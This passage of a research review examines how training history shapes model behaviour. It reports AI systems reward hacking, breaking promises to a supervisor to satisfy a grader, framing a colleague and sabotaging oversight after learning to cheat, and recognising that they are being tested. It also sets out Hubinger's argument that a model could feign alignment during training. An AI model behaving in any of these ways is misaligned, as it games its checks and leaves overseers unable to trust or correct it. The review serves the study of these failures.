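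In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. They gave four models coding problems with three possible hacks, one of which was to end the test program early with a success signal. In one setting, the instructions described the hacks but asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack in most runs, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent.

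The results with artificial documents varied even more. Two Olmo models learned to hack, while two GPT-OSS models did not. In a test designed to let it frame a colleague, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters did so in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in a second run with a different random seed. Most other kinds of misalignment were much rarer.

In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the average misalignment rate before reinforcement learning began, so comparing models before and after the whole procedure would overstate the effect of hacking. Golechha and colleagues avoided this by also training models in environments where the hacks were disabled. The larger Olmo model still showed a significant increase over this baseline, but the evidence of an increase in the smaller one was weaker.

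Side effects were narrower in other experiments. After Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some hacks and occasionally found new ones elsewhere, but did not become broadly misaligned. Learning to hack therefore does not always produce the same side effects.

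### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes which trained behaviours carry over beyond training by changing the instructions that accompany the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When the researchers began every training example with an instruction to speak Spanish, then removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

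They then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the instruction, these models still wrote insecure code but were much less misaligned on other questions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The standard loss for language models could produce this effect, because its push to raise a token's score is 1 minus the token's current probability. If an instruction raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

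Two control experiments support this account. In the first, an instruction with similar wording that did not mention the unwanted behaviour failed to prevent misalignment. In the second, the instruction referred to an invented fact and worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

However, the suppressed behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training context. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in several ways of preventing emergent misalignment:

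| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for educational purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

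The cue in the first two rows was an instruction to format answers as a Python string. In the last row, the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. The educational control from the original experiment therefore suppressed misalignment in GPT-4.1 but did not fully remove it, although in GPT-4o the rate stayed below 0.5% even with cues.

In one test of inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 had learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When the researchers restored the training instruction, its misalignment rate was 21.6% if the false answers had come from another model and 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. In other tests, even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that behaviour returned in similar ways after inoculation at an earlier stage of training.

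*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers are prompts that produce internal activity similar to that of the training instruction. This similarity predicted how strongly a prompt acted as a trigger better than the prompt's wording did.

### Default couplings and lasting constraints

A pleiotropic mutation has a fixed set of effects in a given genetic background. If a mutation makes a fly's wing both longer and narrower, selecting for longer wings does not change either effect. The side effects of fine-tuning a network are less fixed, because they depend on the tangent kernel, which changes with the prompts and the current weights, and on what the training data push the model to do.

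Emergent misalignment resembles a correlated response to selection because the training loss contains no term for the unrelated answers. Someone who saw only the finished model might think training had rewarded hostility, much as fly wings can seem to be under selection when selection is acting on something else, which is called apparent selection. The difference is that a developer can add the unrelated questions to the training data.

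The small network shows when this would help. Training on inputs 1 and 2 alone raises the output for inputs 1 and 0 to 1. If the developer adds a second example that requires this output to be −1, the weights can move to −1 and 3, which fit both examples, so the coupling was only a default. But the output for inputs 2 and 4 is always twice the output for inputs 1 and 2. No amount of data can separate these two outputs, so this constraint is lasting and equivalent to a genetic correlation of 1.

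Most of the evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is a default outcome. Models can learn to write insecure code without becoming detectably misaligned if training stops early, mixes in other data or includes a suitable instruction. But the results with cues show that two behaviours separated on ordinary questions may still be coupled in other contexts. A developer who can't test every context may therefore leave the coupling in place, even though the network could represent a solution without it.

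Results were similarly mixed for butterfly eyespots, where selection changed the sizes of different eyespots independently but not their colours. An equivalent experiment on a network would train two behaviours in the same direction and then in opposite directions, with equal amounts of data, and compare how far each behaviour moved. The difference between the two conditions would show how hard it is to change the network's default link between the behaviours.

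### Measuring the kernel between two behaviours

To predict side effects before fine-tuning, researchers would need to measure the kernel between behaviours. Let s_A be the log probability of an insecure answer to a coding request minus that of a secure one, averaged over many requests. Let s_B be the same difference for a harmful and a harmless answer to an unrelated question. The kernel between them is

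K_AB = (∇s_A)ᵀP∇s_B

where P is the optimiser's preconditioner. A small step that raises s_A by one unit should change s_B by about K_AB/K_AA. In the small network, this ratio was 1/5. A biologist predicts a correlated response from the ratio of a genetic covariance to a genetic variance in the same way.

Li and colleagues come close to such a prediction using a simpler measure. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity for 822 user prompts and measured how far each prompt's activity was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the correlation was −0.07.

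This probably overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation for each model's best layer. For the advice datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may make harmful answers easier to give. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from earlier internal activity and explained 20% to 50% of the variance.

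The kernel depends on how the parameters affect each answer, as well as on how similar the internal activity is. Measuring the full kernel could help explain inoculation prompting. The instruction should reduce the training signal from the data if it works by making the training answers less surprising, and reduce K_AB if it works by separating the training context from ordinary questions.

Measuring K_AB once, before training, may not be enough. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) warns that a fixed kernel often fails for networks of realistic width once the parameters move far. Springer and colleagues' result shows how a side effect can appear even if K_AB starts at zero, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment often emerged late in fine-tuning. A fair test would be to recalculate K_AB at each checkpoint and check whether it rises before the rate of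 misaligned answers does.

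## Repeated runs and the role of history

Researchers can test whether history matters by running a process several times from the same starting point and measuring how much the results differ. Restarting it from saved intermediate states can also show when an outcome became likely. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes two meanings of historical contingency that match these experiments: one state can lead to different outcomes, and an outcome can depend on an earlier state.

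### Replaying bacterial evolution

In 1988, the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive. The medium contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't bring the citrate into the cell.

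For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved this ability, although each had produced billions of mutations. Then citrate users appeared in one population and made up about 0.5% of it at generation 31,500. After further mutations improved the ability, the population grew to several times its earlier size.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations. If the ability required only one very rare mutation, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to evolve it. If it also depended on earlier mutations, bacteria from later generations should evolve it more often.

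In three experiments, researchers revived bacteria from 12 to 14 points in the population's history and let them evolve again. The first repeated the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread very large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the food source and waited 59 and 45 days.

| Experiment | Cultures | New citrate users | Expected average starting generation | Observed average | Probability by chance |
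|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 | 24,917 | 31,750 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 340 | 5 | 28,382 | 32,100 | 0.0007 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 | 22,571 | 27,563 | 0.08 |

The expected averages assume that every generation is equally likely to produce citrate users. All 17 cases came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later, and under that assumption the combined probability of the three results is below 0.0001. Blount and colleagues concluded that some earlier mutation had made the ability easier to evolve, an effect called potentiation.

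Mutation rates alone would have been weaker evidence, because the estimated ranges for the ancestor and for later bacteria overlap. In later bacteria that had already produced citrate users, Blount and colleagues estimated 0.66 mutations to citrate use per trillion cells per generation, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 2.4. The ancestor produced no citrate users, which put its rate below 0.36.

Potentiation may also have involved competition. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and their share of the population fell from 19% to about 1% shortly before they took over, probably because a rival had gained a mutation that helped it compete for glucose. An earlier mutation that improved growth on acetate also helped the early citrate users avoid extinction. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) argues that the population had to keep its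 potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the 12 populations to have evolved this ability.

History matters in this way only if mutations interact, as *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains. Suppose either of two mutations raises fitness by 5% on its own, but having both lowers it by 5%. Once one mutation has spread, selection acts against the other.

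### Branching a training run

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for some number of steps, made two copies of each, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. They then tested networks whose weights lay at 30 points along a straight line between the two copies' final weights.

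Two solutions are mode connected if a path of nearly constant error joins them, and linearly mode connected if the path is straight. Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight path between its copies. The table shows how much training each network needed before its copies ended up linearly connected.

| Network | Images | Share of training completed |
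|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

When the copies separated at the very start, every network except LeNet did no better than random guessing at some point on the line between them. The shorter training time left to later copies does not explain the result, because ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable at the same point even when the copies trained for the full number of steps after separating. These figures are for test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

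Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier along the line between their weights. For example, a network outputs whatever number it receives if it has two ReLU units, one with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other with incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. Halfway between the two versions, however, all the weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero.

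*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models that can't be linearly connected use dissimilar mechanisms. The swapped network shows that this can be true only if equivalent units are matched first. In a similar case in biology, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the viruses' genotypes but not their measured traits.

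Training runs are hard to repeat exactly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites experiments in which runs diverged even though they used the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The causes were tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations or one small early disturbance.

### Equal scores and different generalisation

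Runs can differ in ways that the usual tests don't detect. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random selection of examples for each training step.

In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs.

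According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful models used syntax, while the others relied on something close to counting shared words. The paper also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that sorting the models by mode connectivity gives essentially the same two groups, so in this case the barrier between the groups corresponded to a difference in behaviour.

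Smaller differences in scores may come from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated deviation with unlimited test questions was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The limited test set therefore accounts for about 93% of the variance between runs of the smaller model and about 14% for the larger one.

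Repeated pretraining runs also produce stable scores but variable answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was arranged into batches. Accuracy was consistent across runs of the same size, except for two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

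Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since models this small can't reliably answer many of the questions.

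Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities across five training runs of each model size. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although the loss kept falling in every run. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest model were about as different from one another at the end of training as at the start.

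The runs differed most on rare tokens. By the end of training, they agreed less on these tokens than before training. An average over ordinary text could therefore make runs look more alike than they are in unusual situations.

Fine-tuning also affects tendencies that accuracy scores don't measure. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds and found that measures of human-like cognitive biases varied slightly more between runs than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Averaging over the seeds gave a more reliable estimate of each model's biases.

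### The order of training stages

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that a population's history includes the order of the conditions it experienced and the order of the mutations it acquired. A network's history similarly includes the data it was trained on and what it learned from them.

The order of the data can matter even in the two-weight network. Suppose both weights start at zero and the network trains to a perfect fit on the two tasks from the gradient interference example. Task A requires an output of 5 for inputs 1 and 2, and task B requires an output of −1 for inputs 1 and 0.

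| Training | Final weights | Output on task A | Output on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −1 and 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B, then A | 0.2 and 2.4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Both together | −1 and 3 | 5 | −1 |

The later task partly overwrites the earlier one, so each order gives a different result. Training on both together removes the effect of history, because only one pair of weights fits both tasks.

Some effects of an early training stage are consistent across runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) adds a stage of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining. In three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, the extra stage changed average performance on each category of practical task in the same direction every time. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, which is smaller than the 1.6-point difference between seeds without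 the extra stage.

An early stage of training can also affect how a model responds to a later one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) put small models through pretraining and alignment training on artificial tasks, then fine-tuned them for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task. The results suggest that when a task was hard to learn, the misaligned behaviour spread to other subjects only if the models had seen misaligned examples in pretraining. This resembles potentiation, because early training made a later change easier. It may also help explain emergent misalignment, but testing this in natural language would require many expensive pretraining runs.

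Other preferences settle partway through training and then persist. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks that ask a language model for a random choice. The model's favourite answers emerged during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and it chose them more often after later stages. Answer patterns from one family of models also predicted the favourites of a separately trained family, so a preference that persists through training is not necessarily an accident of one run.

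Early training can also make a network less able to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. For example, if a weight is the product uv, its learning speed is proportional to its metric, u² + v². If an early stage leaves both parameters at 0.001, the weight starts learning the next task a million times more slowly than if both were 1.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) uses the word "ossification" for pretraining that leaves a network less able to adapt to new data. A comment on Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points to this paper.

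### Escaping from an early choice

A protein with 100 amino acids has 1,900 variants that differ from it by one amino acid. If all of them are less fit, the population can't improve without an unusual event, such as two changes at once. A network with 410 million parameters can move in 410 million independent directions, and it is at a local minimum only if the loss rises or stays level in all of them.

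Networks are therefore less likely to run out of routes. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found curved paths of nearly constant error between image classifiers trained from different random starts. Hebbar and Hubinger list an abundance of such paths as one possible reason for low path dependence.

But gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow a path just because it exists. A language model that relies on shared words can fit its training data about as well as one that uses syntax, and a level path between them has no slope to follow. A developer could move the model toward using syntax by adding training examples in which counting shared words gives the wrong answer. The bacteria had the opposite problem, because selection would have rewarded efficient use of citrate but they lacked the mutations for it.

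Developers can also return to a saved checkpoint, mix the training stages together or start again. Lenski's frozen samples give microbiologists some of the same options, but a natural population can't return to an earlier state. Cost is the main limit for developers. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to repeat larger runs.

Reinforcement learning may depend more on history, because a model's own behaviour determines which examples it learns from next. If two strategies earn the same reward, one may come up more often by chance, become more probable and displace the other. Genetic drift can eliminate one of two equally fit versions of a gene in much the same way.

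### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

Path dependence also matters in arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this will help it pursue a different goal later. Such a model can behave just like an aligned one throughout training. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger asks whether gradient descent would produce an aligned model or a deceptive one under high and low path dependence. In both cases, Hubinger assumes that the training objective is complex and that training is varied enough to require the model to understand it fully.

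If path dependence is high, the order of learning matters. Hubinger's argument for deception then has four steps:

1. Early in training, the model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin may learn to go right if the coin is always at the right-hand end.
2. Improving these substitutes soon brings smaller gains, so training also improves the model's knowledge of the world, including how its own training works.
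3. The model now understands what its developers want better than its goals reflect. Gradient descent can close this gap by extending the goals into the future, because a model with long-term goals has a reason to do whatever training rewards for now.
4. The model's performance no longer depends on what its goals are, so training has little reason to correct them.

Hubinger thinks this route is shorter than perfecting the model's goals or teaching it to identify and follow its developers' wishes in every situation.

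If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes, and Hubinger expects a preference for simplicity to determine which one. An aligned model must store a complex goal or a reliable way of identifying it. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out what its developers want when it needs to. Working this out takes extra computation, but Hubinger doubts that training favours fast computation strongly enough to prevent deception.

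Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but expected deception by default in either case. Evidence about path dependence therefore can't settle whether deception is the default, but it can show which of the two arguments is relevant. Hebbar and Hubinger explain that high path dependence would make checks and corrections partway through training more useful, but could also mean that small differences between companies' methods lead to very different models.

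They note that consistency over time and consistency between runs are separate questions. The random-choice experiments showed both kinds of consistency, since preferences persisted through later stages and were similar in different model families. High and low path dependence are therefore not the only possibilities, as Hubinger also acknowledges.

Some critics question the argument itself. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), notes that the route training takes may not matter if gradient descent in effect compares deceptive and aligned models directly and favours one kind. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance of deception below 1% and expects developers to keep using unsupervised pretraining, so a model might understand what they want before it has any long-term goals.

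The experiments Hubinger cites are only partly relevant. The BERT results, cited as evidence for high path dependence, show that models with nearly equal test scores can behave very differently on new inputs. But counting shared words is a method for solving a task rather than a goal, and two models with the same goal could differ in how well they understand syntax.

Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with random sampling as evidence for low path dependence. But their test images resembled the training images, and a deceptive model and an aligned one could give the same answers on familiar inputs. Hubinger also cites grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic suddenly learns the exact rule after a long period of poor performance on new problems. Every successful run has to give the same answers in arithmetic, so grokking is weak evidence about tasks where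 several goals would fit the training data.

A replay experiment could test when an agent's behavior becomes fixed during training. Researchers could save checkpoints while training an agent to collect a coin that is always on the right, finish training many copies from each checkpoint, and then move the coin. If copies from early checkpoints varied in whether they went right or to the coin, while those from later checkpoints all made the same choice, that choice would have become fixed between those checkpoints. To conclude that the agents had different objectives, the researchers would also need to check that all of them could find and reach the coin in its new position.

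## Tests that separate a learned goal from the training goal

Moving the coin is an example of a common way to test which goal an agent has learned. During training, two goals lead to the same behaviour, so an agent pursuing either one earns the same reward. Researchers then put the agent in a situation where the goals lead to different behaviour and see what it does. If it acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal, they call this goal misgeneralisation.

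*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Both goals fit the training, just as many pairs of weights perfectly fitted the small network's single example, so which goal the agent learns depends on implicit bias or chance.

### Goals, habits and lost skills

An agent can fail a test without having learned a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require three things of a convincing example: the agent does well in training but badly in the test, it visibly keeps its skills, and it performs some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the test. The agent must also be able to do the intended task in the test situation after a little extra training or prompting. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

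In one of their examples, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot showed it the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot around obstacles, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

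The two kinds of failure may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better understanding of how actions affect the world would help an agent that lacks skill. But it could make an agent with the wrong goal worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward that goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical way to tell a goal from a habit. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it would be under many fixed rules that involve no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it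 started somewhere else.

This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the researcher considers possible. Language models add another difficulty. Researchers can usually assume that an animal has a drive such as feeding or mating and infer its beliefs from its behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a language model's drives, if it has any, are as uncertain as its beliefs. A false answer could come from a mistaken belief or from an aim that the answer serves. If the model only converses, researchers also have no separate actions to compare with its words.

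### The coin and the maze

The best-known experiments used small game-playing agents. They are old by the standards of AI research, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agents earned points only by collecting a coin, which was worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end.

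An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, so the number collected is a poor measure of what the agent is trying to do. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

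Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

Because the coin was always next to a wall in training, the agent might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The part of the system that chose actions and the part that evaluated them had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

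Moving right is close to a habit, even if the agent jumps over obstacles along the way. A second experiment gives better evidence of a goal. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The mazes differed and reaching the corner usually required detours, so a fixed habit of moving up and right would not have been enough.

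More varied training also helped in the maze, but less readily. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in successive experiments. As the region grew, agents became more likely to find cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large, possibly because an agent could earn almost full reward in training by going to the region first and then looking for the cheese there.

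In a third experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line instead. Agents went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This preference is a clear case of implicit bias, because following colour and following shape had earned the same reward in training.

In the last experiment, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they had no use for half of them.

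### Short episodes and redundant questions

Shah and colleagues found similar effects when training left out a later stage of the task. In one game, an agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

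The short episodes contained some information about the intended goal, since the agent occasionally ate apples and never earned points for a shield. But preferring shields lost it so few points in training that it could still score well.

Another agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned to chop quickly, wiped out almost all the trees, and earned almost nothing for a long time. With further training, it eventually learned to leave enough standing for their numbers to recover. But when the researchers prevented trees from growing back once all of them were gone, the agent could not undo its mistake.

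The language model in these experiments was Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before calculating an answer. Gopher then correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to answer once all the values were known.

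### Which factor decided the outcome

These experiments show that the agent's training data can determine which goal it learns. They reveal less about the other possible causes.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied in training | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Share of levels with a moved coin | Whether the coin was harder to detect than the direction |
| Cheese | Size of the region containing the cheese | Whether location was easier to learn |
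| Yellow line | Nothing | Whether colour was easier to detect than shape |
| Keys and chests | Nothing | Whether scarce keys or more frequent success with keys mattered |
| Shields and apples | Length of episodes | Why the agent learned a mixture of the two goals |
| Gopher | Nothing | Whether the examples or earlier training mattered more |

Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across several random seeds, so chance probably did not decide the outcomes of their experiments. They did not isolate the effect of the optimiser. Their agents had not been trained on other tasks beforehand, so earlier training could not have given them a preference.

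In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the training method and the share of levels that separate the two goals. They also worked out when misgeneralisation is possible. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then scores 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this agent. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after training, the same agent scores only 0.1 on average.

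Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. The corner-seeking agent has an average regret of 0.01 on the original training levels, but a regret of 1 on any level where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that searches for high regret would keep presenting such levels until the agent learned to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also scores within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

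In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods led to it less often, though they didn't always find the ideal solution. These methods change which levels the agent practises on, so their success is further evidence that the frequency of informative examples matters, but it doesn't show what a different optimiser would do with the same examples. The methods also depend on developers being able to create the informative levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

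### Predicting the goal before training

Researchers had informally anticipated some of these results. Matthew Barnett suggested the keys-and-chests environment in 2019 as a simple way to demonstrate misalignment, and Hubinger proposed the idea behind the cheese maze in 2020. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback, but they leave open which ones agents are most likely to learn.

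The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues can't settle this either. It shows when an agent with the wrong goal could score well enough, but they deliberately left out the inductive bias that would lead training to produce that agent. No study appears to have ranked several possible goals by how easy they are to learn, predicted which one an agent would adopt, and then trained the agent to check.

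Such a study could start with the yellow line. The researchers could measure how quickly a network learns to recognise each colour and each shape. They could then vary that speed separately from how often colour and shape disagree in training, using several optimisers and seeds for each combination. If agents switched to following shape whenever shapes were easier to recognise, ease of recognition would explain the original result.

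### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for a goal in language models by changing what a model believes rather than moving an object. It studies whether models try to satisfy their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that follows its developers' wishes act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

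Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on artificial documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then worked on a task that made them choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise at two points in the training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

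| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the copies matters more than either rate alone, because both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises in the early checkpoint, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless preferences, such as which of two coding styles to use. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The model's responses changed comparatively little over training when the documents described disagreements that didn't involve the grader, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more willing to follow whatever the documents described.

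This is stronger evidence of a goal than running past a coin, because a fixed habit of breaking promises would not depend on what the model believed about the grader. The measurement still can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since the same model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

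Training evidently affected the outcome, but the o3 results don't show which part of it was responsible. The later checkpoint had more practice with graders and was probably also better at working out what they check. In a second, more direct experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This shows that earlier training can strengthen a goal, although learning to cheat may have changed the model in other ways too.

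### When models recognise the test

Unlike the CoinRun agent, current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This Chinese news report covers *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release.

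A model can consider that it may be being tested without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, this activity connected awareness of being tested with a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse.

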